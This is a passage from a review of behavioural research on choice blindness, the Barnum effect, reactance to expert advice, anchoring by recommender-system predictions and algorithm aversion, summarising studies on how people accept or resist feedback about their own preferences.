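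The same method worked on politics, which matters more to most people than attractive strangers do. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked volunteers in Malmö and Lund before the Swedish general election of 2010 how they planned to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Someone who wanted higher petrol taxes might then have to explain why they wanted lower ones.

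The experimenter changed nearly seven answers per person and asked about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of those, usually saying that they had misread the question, and only one suspected a trick. The experimenter and the participant then added up the answers. The total put 92% of participants in the opposite camp, and all of them accepted it as their own. People who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no more likely to correct an answer.

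Afterwards, their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false result on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among people whose answers were unaltered. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were open to changing sides, compared with at most 10% in polls. But the 48% includes 12% of participants who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched sides, and about another 25% either became undecided or stopped being undecided. The study measured voting intentions minutes after the trick, so the results don't show how anyone voted.

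About half of the people whose intentions did not change said they went by their ideology or how they had voted before. Strong opinions on an issue may also make people harder to sway. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) used the same trick in Buenos Aires, and people were more likely to catch a change to an answer they felt strongly about.

### Noticing without objecting

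People who say nothing about a switch may have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments at the University of Tübingen that tested this. The researchers had participants choose between pictures on a computer, swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials, and recorded the size of participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the manipulated pairs.

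With colour photographs, 41 participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time and later identified 83% of the rest. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant exclaimed on seeing the wrong picture, then calmly explained why they had chosen it. With black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original studies, people objected to 60% of the switches and later identified 29% of the rest. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened at switched pictures they hadn't objected to.

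These experiments differ from the Swedish ones. People readily suspect a computer glitch or a wrong keypress of their own, but they have little reason to suspect that a photograph changed as it crossed a table. Eight switches are also easier to spot than three. So nobody knows how many of the silent participants in 2005 had noticed a switch. Even in Tübingen, about a quarter of the switched faces were neither reported nor recognised.

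If many people did notice the switches, the evidence for lasting changes in preference is weaker too. Johansson and colleagues reject the idea that participants were obliging the researchers, because those who reported a switch changed their preferences least. But people who noticed and kept quiet would have counted as not noticing. They may have felt awkward about rejecting a face they had defended out loud a few minutes earlier. They seem less likely to have kept up the pretence when rating 30 faces one at a time, so some of the change was probably real.

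Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the source. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a face-choice task with a fake Windows error. An actor playing the experimenter then either fixed it confidently or admitted that he didn't really know how. At the next switch, 44% of people who had met the incompetent experimenter said they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% who had met the competent one and 13% who had seen no error. The difference had mostly disappeared by the last switch. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the research team sound inexperienced had a similar effect, but only on the first switch.

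Marchant and colleagues suggest that people weigh their own uncertain memory against their confidence that the experimenter doesn't make mistakes. If so, accepting false feedback can be reasonable. Someone who is unsure which of two strangers she preferred, and sees no reason for a scientist to get it wrong, should probably accept what the card in her hand shows. The same reasoning becomes risky when people overestimate how reliable the source is, as they seem to do with machines said to read their emotions.

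### Machines that tell people how they feel

In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker had people write on a web page about their experiences over the previous three days while a "mood meter" appeared to respond to their words. The researchers had already built models that predicted mood well from journal entries, but they made this meter move at random. They told participants that the system was intelligent and asked how accurate it seemed. They concluded that users may place excessive trust in an algorithm presented as intelligent.

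This could be partly because the writers interpreted the feedback charitably. Three days usually include something good and something bad, so a writer can find a reason for almost any movement of the needle. An experiment in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) went further, testing whether feedback changes what people think they are feeling. Its 64 participants received feedback from a sensor that measures electrical activity in the skin, which rises when people sweat slightly, as they can from either excitement or anxiety. The system described a high reading as "alert and engaged" to some participants and as "stressed" to others, and gave the rest no interpretation.

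The labels significantly influenced what people thought they felt. Many participants deferred to the system even though they had ways of testing it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the sensor could detect something about their emotions that they could not. The same researchers surveyed 188 people and found that many expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively.

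This belief is partly reasonable, because a sensor can detect sweating that its wearer hasn't noticed. But the sensor doesn't measure whether the sweating comes from interest or dread, and participants who deferred to it on that question had better evidence of their own.

Explaining how such a system works does not reliably lead people to trust it the right amount. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that explanations reduced the confidence of users who already had their own idea of how a system worked, because these users focused on its flaws. Explanations helped users who had no such idea.

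### Profiles that fit everybody

People too readily believed descriptions of themselves long before computers produced them. In 1949 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, and told each student that they were an individual sketch based on the test. The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their personality, and the average was 4.26. Psychologists now call this tendency the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

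Forer's statements could be accurate without distinguishing one student from another. One of them told students that they had a great need for others to like and admire them, which is true of most people. When people rate a profile as accurate, their rating is therefore poor evidence that the system has learned anything about them as individuals, and a company that asks users whether its profile "sounds like you" may learn little from the answers.

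A more recent experiment found similar credulity about AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour and attributed them to an AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Those who believed in the paranormal or had a positive attitude to AI tended to find the AI's predictions more valid and more personal, but a habit of analytical thinking made no detectable difference.

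### Discovery or limit

Forer's students welcomed their sketch, while some of Wu and colleagues' students made choices that contradicted theirs. One explanation is that Forer's sketch fit any behavior. His students read, for example, that they were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, so they could go to a party or stay at home without contradicting it. But if a student reads that she is more brand conscious than average, buying a cheap battery counts as evidence against the description.

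The direction of a label may matter for the same reason. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) used false feedback about survey answers to make Americans see themselves as more open to the candidate they opposed. The researchers called this moderation open-mindedness, and they suspect that people might have responded differently to the word "wishy-washy". "Open-minded" is more flattering, and it also leaves a voter free to do anything. Wu and colleagues guess that independent people would resist even a label that praises their independence, but nobody in their studies received one.

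The studies also differ in whether they told people what they had done or what they were like. In the face and election experiments, participants held what looked like their own choice or their own answer sheet. Nobody claimed to know them, so they had nobody to defy. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may find self-knowledge less limiting when they acquire it themselves than when someone else supplies it. However, referring to people's past behaviour is not enough to prevent reactance. The shopping profiles began by telling people what their choices revealed, and people high in trait reactance still went against the profile. It may have mattered who drew the conclusion, since the Swedish voters helped to add up their own scores, whereas the shoppers were told the result.

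Bhattacharjee, Berger and Menon (2014) found that managers prefer advertisements that explicitly tie a product to the customer's identity, but that these advertisements can backfire. They attribute this to people's desire to feel that expressing an identity is their own doing. An advertiser can damage that feeling without reducing the number of products people can choose from.

The effect of feedback also depends on who receives it, because identical profiles pushed Wu and colleagues' participants in opposite directions. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish the rule they seem to suggest, that people accept a record of their own behaviour and resist a label, especially if they value their independence. The Swedish studies did not measure trait reactance, and the American quizzes did not include a doctored record. A direct test would give every shopper the same false information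 about their taste for brands, but let half of them work it out from an altered list of their own purchases and tell the other half the conclusion. If reactance depends on who draws the conclusion, people with high trait reactance should go against the profile only when they are told it.

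## Product recommendations and predicted ratings

Online shops and streaming services usually infer customers' tastes for them and present the conclusion as a recommendation or a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. In experiments, some people did the opposite of what an expert recommended, while people shown a predicted rating mostly moved towards it.

### Granola bars and cars

The evidence for resistance comes from four experiments that Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, 130 students read about four recipes for a new granola bar. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories. Bar B was worse on both, with a score of 8 and 365 calories. Bar A also tasted better and had fewer calories than bar D, so the sensible choice was between A and C, and 124 of the students chose one of them.

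Each student first read one piece of advice that strongly recommended for or against either bar B or bar C. The advice came from either *Health and Fitness* magazine or someone who had taken part in a taste test at a suburban mall. The students then said which bars they would take if they could have three.

| Advice | Number of C bars chosen (magazine) | Number of C bars chosen (shopper) | Satisfaction out of 10 (magazine) | Satisfaction out of 10 (shopper) |
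|---|---|---|---|---|
| For C, the good bar | 2.12 | 1.81 | 8.78 | 7.08 |
| Against C | 2.71 | 1.41 | 4.74 | 7.75 |
| For B, the bad bar | 2.31 | 1.50 | 6.19 | 7.41 |
| Against B | 1.71 | 1.53 | 8.10 | 7.13 |

The shopper's advice made no reliable difference, but students who read the magazine's warning against bar C chose more of that bar than students who read its praise. Those who read the warning were also much less satisfied with the experience of deciding, and found it harder. If they had merely thought the magazine was wrong, they could have ignored its advice, as other students ignored the shopper's.

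Students welcomed advice that agreed with the numbers they were shown. Those who read praise for the good bar or criticism of the bad one were the most satisfied of the eight groups. Fitzsimons and Lehmann conclude that unsolicited advice provokes reactance when it contradicts what people already think.

The second experiment tested whether people resist only when they have a choice to defend. All 90 students read the magazine's advice for or against bar C. Half had learned that if they were picked to receive samples, they would get the bar they chose, and the other half that they would get one at random. When the magazine advised against bar C, 95% of the students who expected to get their choice chose it anyway, compared with 44% of those who expected a random bar. When the magazine recommended it, the two groups did not differ reliably. This fits Brehm's claim that people must have a freedom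 before anyone can threaten it. The students who defied the magazine while expecting to get their choice found the decision the hardest, but were also the most confident they had chosen correctly, averaging 9.5 out of 10.

People who might actually receive their chosen bar could also have read the taste and calorie figures more carefully, and bar C looked good on both. Fitzsimons and Lehmann admit they cannot rule this out for the first two experiments. In the last two, they measured students' trait reactance and asked how much they cared about the product, which did not affect their choices. The third experiment used the granola bars again, with 119 students. In the fourth, 99 students chose among three small cars after reading advice from *Car and Driver* magazine about the most attractive one.

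| Expert advice | Students high in trait reactance who chose the option | Students low in trait reactance who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| For granola bar C | 53% | 63% |
| Against granola bar C | 79% | 36% |
| For car A | 47% | 53% |
| Against car A | 92% | 52% |

When choosing granola bars, students low in trait reactance followed the magazine's advice and the others defied it. Their responses cancelled out, averaging about 58% for either kind of advice. Responses also cancelled out with Wu and colleagues' invented shopping profiles. A weakness of both experiments, as of Gorny and colleagues' study, is that students filled in the trait questionnaire only after choosing.

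### Did the advice contradict anyone?

Fitzsimons and Lehmann did not ask students what they preferred before giving them advice. They assumed, with support from pretests, that most would favour the option that looked best on paper. But in the first experiment, only 59% to 69% of the students who heard from the shopper, and seem to have ignored him, picked bar C when they could choose just one. Most of the rest presumably wanted bar A, so a warning against C agreed with what they were going to do anyway.

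Yet 93% of the students who read the magazine's warning chose C. Some of them would probably have taken A if nobody had advised them, which puts them in much the same position as Brehm's golfer, Mr Smith. This is only a weak hint, because the groups had only about 16 students each. The warning may also have drawn attention to bar C and reminded people that it was the tastiest. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suspect that unwanted advice can provoke reactance even when it fits someone's preferences perfectly, but they leave the question to future research.

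None of the four experiments had a group that received no advice. The shopper groups in the first experiment come closest, and they chose between 1.4 and 1.8 C bars on average. Students who read the magazine's praise for bar C chose an average of 2.12, so there is no sign that correct advice from an expert put people off.

The magazine also had no information about the students. It told them which bar was good, whereas a recommender system tells each customer what they will like. A predicted rating is a purer example because it makes a claim about the person without telling them what to choose.

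### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to rate films they had rated before. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier rating. Others saw a "predicted" rating that was really their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point. Their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction. However, people could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

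Someone who half remembers a film may reasonably treat a predicted rating as a reminder. To rule this out, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had people rate things they had just seen. They reported the experiments in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) and then in a journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some read beforehand that the recommender system predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and others that it predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the low number gave the episode 2.78 on average, people who saw the high one gave it 3.48, and people who saw no number gave it 3.22.

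The second experiment used real predictions from a recommender system, which the researchers built from the first group's ratings of popular television programmes. The system predicted how 197 new participants would rate a show they hadn't seen. Some participants saw the unaltered prediction, some saw it raised by 1.5 points, some saw it lowered by 1.5 points, and the rest saw no prediction. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes. Each saw ten unaltered predictions and thirty that the researchers had raised or lowered by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

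| Displayed prediction | Average rating of television show, relative to the real prediction | Average rating of jokes, relative to the real prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points too high | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| Unaltered | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| 1.5 points too low | −0.12 | −0.53 |
| None | +0.14 | −0.04 |

Each point of distortion moved the joke ratings by about 0.35 points. The effect was smaller for television, at 0.23 points for each point of difference in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second.

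The researchers had to alter the predictions to detect this anchoring. Suppose someone would give a show 3 stars without any prompting, the system predicts 3, and they give it 3. Nobody can tell whether the prediction influenced them, because it matches their own opinion. If the system displays 4.5 and they give 3.5, comparing many such people with others who saw a different number shows that the extra half star came from the display. A company that only displays its unaltered predictions can't make this comparison. It may therefore overestimate its accuracy, because some customers shift their ratings toward its predictions.

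### Where the defiance went

Unaltered predictions are the closest these experiments come to telling people something true about their taste. In the television experiment, showing them had no effect on the average rating. Reactance might not change the average, though, because someone who is told "3 stars" can react against it by giving either 2 or 4. If many people had done this, the ratings would have spread more widely around the prediction, unless other people had moved closer to it by as much. The spread was almost the same with and without a displayed prediction, with standard deviations of 0.96 and 0.94.

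This is mild evidence against the idea that an accurate inference provokes resistance, but the predictions weren't very accurate. They often missed by about a star even when the researchers hadn't altered them. The researchers also chose only shows with predicted ratings between 2.5 and 3.5, to leave room for the distortions. Being told that they will probably find a show fairly good is unlikely to make people feel that their freedom is threatened.

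The altered predictions are more puzzling when compared with the granola bar experiments. A predicted rating that is far too low contradicts a viewer's opinion about as directly as a magazine's warning does. In their first experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues showed some people the prediction only after they had watched the episode, when they presumably had an opinion of it, and it pulled their ratings just as strongly. The credibility of the source mattered in both sets of experiments, but with opposite results. Students defied an expert and ignored a shopper, whereas viewers moved towards the predictions of a system described with confidence, but not reliably towards those of one described as being in the early stages of development. With the early-stage description, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25.

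A plausible explanation is that the viewers had no choice to protect. The researchers had already picked the show, and the viewers' ratings had no consequences. Similarly, Fitzsimons and Lehmann's students stopped defying the magazine when they expected to be given a bar at random. So contradicting people's opinions may provoke reactance only when they are also making a decision.

Alternatively, the predicted rating may change the answer people give without much changing how they feel. Seeing "4.5" just before filling in a five-point scale may bring the high end of the scale to mind. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that predictions shown as graphics influenced people's ratings less than predictions shown as numbers, although no design removed the influence. They conclude that the match between the displayed scale and the answer scale accounts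 for only part of the effect. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) also cite a field experiment by Aridor and colleagues on the film site MovieLens. Recommendations there changed both what members expected of films and what they watched, which is hard to attribute to the format of a questionnaire.

A few people may have reacted against the predictions without affecting the averages. For each person who rated the jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues calculated the correlation between the distortion in the displayed predictions and the person's ratings. The correlations averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. A negative correlation means that the person's ratings moved away from the distortions. But with only a few dozen jokes per person, a correlation of −0.27 could easily be chance.

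### A film assigned by the service

Some services not only predict what viewers want but also start the next programme themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Autonomy In Streaming Platforms*, Gonçalves, Costa Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the service's choice matches the viewer's. They asked 323 American Netflix users to imagine that a new AI tool was offering them two options. Some could choose freely. The rest said which option they wanted and were then told that the tool was assigning them one to balance the number of viewers. Whether they got the option they wanted was random.

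People who chose for themselves rated their satisfaction with the tool at 6.91 out of 9. Those assigned the option they wanted rated it 6.69, which was not reliably lower, and those assigned the other option rated it 6.22. Losing the choice seems to have mattered little when people still got the option they wanted.

This is almost Mr Smith's Sunday afternoon, and people did not react as he did. But nobody watched anything or lost an evening, and participants hardly noticed the loss of freedom. They rated how far the tool had assigned the option, from 1 for freedom to 9 for assigned. People with a free choice averaged 5.42, and people given their preferred option averaged 6.03. We can therefore learn little from their satisfaction about how people respond when they do notice a loss of freedom. The tool also gave a bureaucratic reason for its choice and didn't claim to know what they wanted.

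Two earlier experiments in the same paper are harder to use as evidence. In the first, people who had to use the tool were less satisfied than people who could decline it (5.86 against 6.48), but the reported test statistic is too small for the reported significance level. In the second, people preferred suggestions that matched their taste to ones that didn't (6.17 against 4.56), but that would be true whoever made the suggestions.

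### Advice that people asked for

In their article's subtitle, Fitzsimons and Lehmann attribute the contrary choices to unsolicited advice, but all the advice in their experiments was unsolicited. The experiments therefore can't show whether the students would have taken the magazine's warning better if they had looked for it. They probably would have, since someone who asks for a recommendation has little reason to see it as an intrusion.

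Laban and Araujo (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, appear to test this, because they compare "user-initiated" with "system-initiated" recommendations. In their experiment, 266 Americans got restaurant suggestions from either an ordinary website or a chatbot called Emma, which greeted them and spoke in the first person. Everyone first gave their favourite cuisine, budget and preferred location. The system then told some of them that it had based its suggestions on their answers, and told the others that it had used their online behaviour and social media information.

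The two groups therefore did the same things, and the labels refer to where the information supposedly came from, not to who started the conversation. With the chatbot, people who thought it had used their online behaviour felt less in control, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and saw more risk in using it, by 1.14 points. They were also less inclined to follow its suggestions, by 0.77 points, even after the researchers adjusted for perceived control, trust and risk. On the website, people also trusted the system less and saw more risk when it claimed to have used their online behaviour, but they felt no less in control.

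The loss of perceived control most resembles reactance, and it appeared only when the system behaved like a person, which fits the energy-saving studies that Steindl and colleagues review. The effect on perceived risk was larger, and that measure included worries about privacy, so these probably explain much of the reluctance. People may also have found it odd to answer three questions and then hear that the system had relied on something else. The restaurants were fictional, and the system had no access to anyone's online behaviour.

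Accuracy can't explain these results, because the system had the same amount of information about both groups. People welcomed the same suggestion less when they believed the system had learned things about them that they hadn't told it. To test whether asking for advice matters, a study would have to keep the data the same and let only some people request the advice.

### Who knows best what someone will like

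When people reject a prediction about their own taste, they may be right. Chen and colleagues compared MovieLens members' predictions of how they would like unseen films with predictions from the site and other recommender systems. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site asked members on its homepage how they thought they would rate particular films. Members ignored 98.8% of these requests but gave 26,020 answers. In 551 cases, they rated the film at least a day after answering.

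The members' own guesses correlated 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for systems that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings. Members' guesses were off by 0.61 stars on average, and the best system's predictions by 0.72. Adding a member's guess to all the information the systems used reduced the squared error of the prediction by 26%. Chen and colleagues suggest that people know things about a film that their past ratings don't reflect, such as that the trailer didn't interest them or that a friend raved about it.

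The members had some advantages. The comparison covers only films that they went on to rate, and people tend to watch what they expect to like. Someone who guessed four stars might also feel inclined to give four stars later. Chen and colleagues checked this second problem with films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. The guesses couldn't have influenced these ratings, and the correlation between the two was still 0.67, although the trained systems did as well as the members or better on these old and heavily rated films. For pairs of films a member hadn't seen, the member's guesses gave the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained systems and 56% for the site's predictions. Chance would give 50%.

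Treating every rejected recommendation as reactance is risky, because someone who turns down a film that the service predicts they will love may just have better information than the service does.

### Lists of interests that users can edit

Since people can tell when a system has misjudged them, some companies now let them correct it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "Reality TV". The system checks each proposal against events in the user's history and discards those with too little support. It then removes near-duplicates, applies Meta's content policies, and displays some of the interests that remain. The user can delete an interest or add one, such as painting, even if nothing in their history suggests it.

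These edits override the system's inferences until the user changes them. For each new interest, the system fetches matching videos, temporarily boosts them in the ranking, and reserves a few of the top places for them. In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues removed these three functions one after another. The share of new interests for which users got a matching video the same day fell by about 33 percentage points in total.

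Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to review the interests on their lists. Users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 interests accurate, or on average rejected two of the roughly 18 they each saw. Most people evidently recognised themselves, but the study measured perceived accuracy, and Forer's subjects also judged his horoscope accurate. Users also reviewed only the interests that the system had selected for display, and it uses others that it doesn't show them.

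A better test mixes in descriptions of other people. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) describes an April 2025 experiment in which users of the music service Deezer each rated 17 descriptions of musical taste written by language models. Twelve were based on the listener's own history and five on other people's. The difference between the two sets of ratings shows how much a description reflects the individual rather than using phrases that would suit anyone.

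*SciNUP* (2025), a paper on recommending scientific literature, cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how representative a profile seemed and how well it worked for choosing songs. A company could therefore show users a flattering profile that they agree with and still recommend things they don't want. It could also recommend well from a profile they don't recognise.

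Brehm's theory suggests that an editable list should provoke less reactance than a fixed one. Someone who dislikes being described as a fan of reality television can delete the label instead of avoiding programmes they enjoy to prove it wrong. The option to edit might help even people who never use it, because they know they can change the description. Meta's accuracy ratings don't test this, since they record whether people agreed with their lists, not how they felt about them. Researchers could test it directly by showing two groups the same list and letting only one group edit it.

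Editing also lets people reject an interest that their behaviour suggests. Guo and colleagues distinguish between having watched something and endorsing it as an interest, so they separately analyse users' reasons for rejecting interests. The man who watches crime series every night but wishes he read more could delete "crime drama" from the list and add "novels". The system would then follow his edits, however many episodes he had watched.

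## Algorithms that predict taste better than friends do

MovieLens members could predict their own ratings better than a recommender system could. Friends and relatives don't seem to predict a person's taste better than such systems, at least in humour. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found in *Making sense of recommendations* (2019) that a recommender system predicted which jokes people would find funny more accurately than strangers, friends or family did. People were still reluctant to rely on the system.

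### Twelve jokes at a museum

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of the experiments in a Valley News column (2016). The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. The members of each pair sat at separate computers and rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw their partner's ratings of four jokes and predicted the partner's ratings of the other eight.

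The recommender system used ratings from 454 people, including the participants. It modelled how people's ratings of any four jokes related to their ratings of the rest. Suppose people who loved a long story about a parrot and hated a pun usually enjoyed a joke about accountants. The system would then predict that someone else with the same likes and dislikes would enjoy the accountant joke too. It needed no information about what the jokes meant or who the person was.

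The visitors predicted their partners' ratings fairly well, but the system did much better. The researchers ran several more contests with thousands of people, and the system was more accurate every time.

This is surprising because the partners had seen the same four ratings and also knew each other. But the system had a different advantage, which a formula from Chen and colleagues makes clear. They split a person's rating of a film into four parts:

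rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is how much people generally like the film, μ is how generously this person rates things, τ is how well the film suits this person, and ε is chance, such as the person's mood that evening. The same formula works for jokes. Someone with hundreds of ratings of a joke can estimate q precisely, but a friend has to guess it, probably from their own reaction. A system can therefore predict a person's ratings better than a friend can without knowing much about what is unusual about that person's taste.

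This matters for reactance because telling someone that they will like a joke nearly everyone likes reveals little about them. Recommender systems do learn something about τ. In the film study, after Chen and colleagues removed what the member's and the film's average ratings could explain, the best system's predictions still correlated 0.47 with the remaining variation in ratings, compared with 0.63 for the members' own guesses.

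Algorithms have outperformed people in similar comparisons. Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which active MovieLens members tried to predict other members' ratings from their profiles. The algorithm was more accurate on average, though some people did better. *Recommendation as Generalization* adds that even strangers could outperform the automated systems when the profile was unusual. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which models using Facebook Likes predicted people's personalities more accurately than their friends and spouses did.

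### Preferring the less accurate source

Preferring a friend's recommendations counts as algorithm aversion here, rather than a sensible choice, only because the friends were less accurate than the algorithm.

Yeomans and colleagues attribute part of the aversion to people's belief that a human's choice of joke is easier to understand than an algorithm's. They conclude that a recommender system has to be both accurate and understood by its users. Explaining how it works might therefore help, although in Springer and Whittaker's study explanations sometimes lowered users' confidence.

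People may also underestimate how useful the information behind recommender systems is. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Gilbert and others in which people predicted how much they would enjoy an event. Their predictions were better when they knew only how a stranger had reacted to it than when they had information about the event itself, but they believed the information about the event would help more. Someone who makes this mistake will expect a system built on strangers' ratings to do badly, and will reject it without feeling that it threatens their freedom.

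### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion" and tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and used information from MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

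Some participants first went through 15 practice cases. Depending on their group, they saw how well the model did, how well they did themselves, or both. Another group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast that came close enough earned a dollar. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78, and their own $1.38.

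People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 to 2.6, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among people who hadn't seen its results. People did not reliably lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own mistakes, although those mistakes were bigger than the model's.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Even these people bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the difference could have been due to chance. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. People also didn't seem to be rejecting the model in the hope that a human might get everything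 exactly right.

In these experiments, people resisted because the model made mistakes, so a more accurate one would presumably have put them off less. This is a problem for services that predict taste, because even a good system is often wrong about films and jokes, and users who are shown its predictions will see its mistakes. People may be more forgiving of a friend who recommends a bad film.

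### A small amount of control

In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. Participants had to forecast how high school students had ranked in a maths test. They learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most then chose between using the model and relying entirely on their own forecasts. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

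| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory study | Chose the model, online study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts were much more likely to choose the model, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Those allowed to move each forecast by up to two percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average.

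People seem to have wanted some say in the result more than a way to correct the model's mistakes. If they had wanted to correct mistakes, they should have cared how much control they got, because a change of two percentiles does little about an error of 17.5. That sounds like reactance, since people who chose the unchangeable model gave up any influence over the forecasts that determined their pay. It also supports the idea that an editable list of interests might bother people less than a fixed one, even if they rarely edit it.

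But in a further experiment, people also preferred to use the forecasts of an ordinary past participant when they could modify them, so the wish for some say was not specific to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues think this is because participants expected both the model and the person to make mistakes. Participants were also free to reject the model, so the experiment did not take a choice away from them. And the forecasts were of strangers' test scores, so the results are weak evidence about how people react to predictions about themselves.

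### Trusting an algorithm more than people

Other experiments found the reverse of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had people make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, is told 163 as advice, and changes the guess to 156.5, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. Ignoring the advice would give it a weight of 0%, and adopting it completely would give it 100%.

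Everyone doing a given task received the same advice, the average of earlier participants' estimates. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully say that the advice came either from an algorithm or from other people.

| What people estimated | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
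| A song's position in the next chart | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date | 38% | 26% |

The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the results for the dating task. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to human advice. In another experiment, 52 people could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm.

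These participants followed an algorithm they knew almost nothing about, so difficulty understanding an algorithm can't be enough to put people off. It may still have contributed to people's reluctance to take a machine's advice on jokes.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In the 2015 studies, most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose the model over their own judgment. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm's mistakes either. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers cite the 2015 studies as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when those studies were about what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake.

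People's preference for algorithms also depends on the alternative. People give too little weight to almost anyone's advice, typically moving only 30–35% of the way towards it, so those who prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than averse to machines. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of someone else's. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

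### Facts, pleasures and peculiar tastes

Some researchers attribute the conflicting results to the kind of task. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *Algorithmic aversion*, Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that consumers may prefer AI to human recommendations for objective decisions, such as those requiring numerical precision or logic. Longoni and Cian (2022) similarly distinguished practical choices, where people more readily accept a machine's recommendation, from choices made for pleasure, where they prefer a human's.

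The dating task doesn't fit this neatly, since attraction is highly subjective. But participants were predicting a stranger's taste, and they may have been willing to let an algorithm judge that while doubting that one could judge their own.

RetailWire's *Are humans biased against AI-driven recommendations* describes two findings that support this reading. When people wanted recommendations matched to their unique preferences, they preferred a human recommender whether the purchase was practical or for pleasure. For products such as perfume and wine, they accepted AI that assisted a human recommender as readily as a human alone. Longoni and other colleagues use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the underlying fear that an algorithm can't account for what is special about a person. This concern first drew attention in research on medical AI.

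People may reject a recommendation because they think the algorithm has too little information about them, or because they feel reactance when it infers their tastes too accurately. A more accurate system should reassure the first group but might annoy the second even more.

### How large the aversion is now

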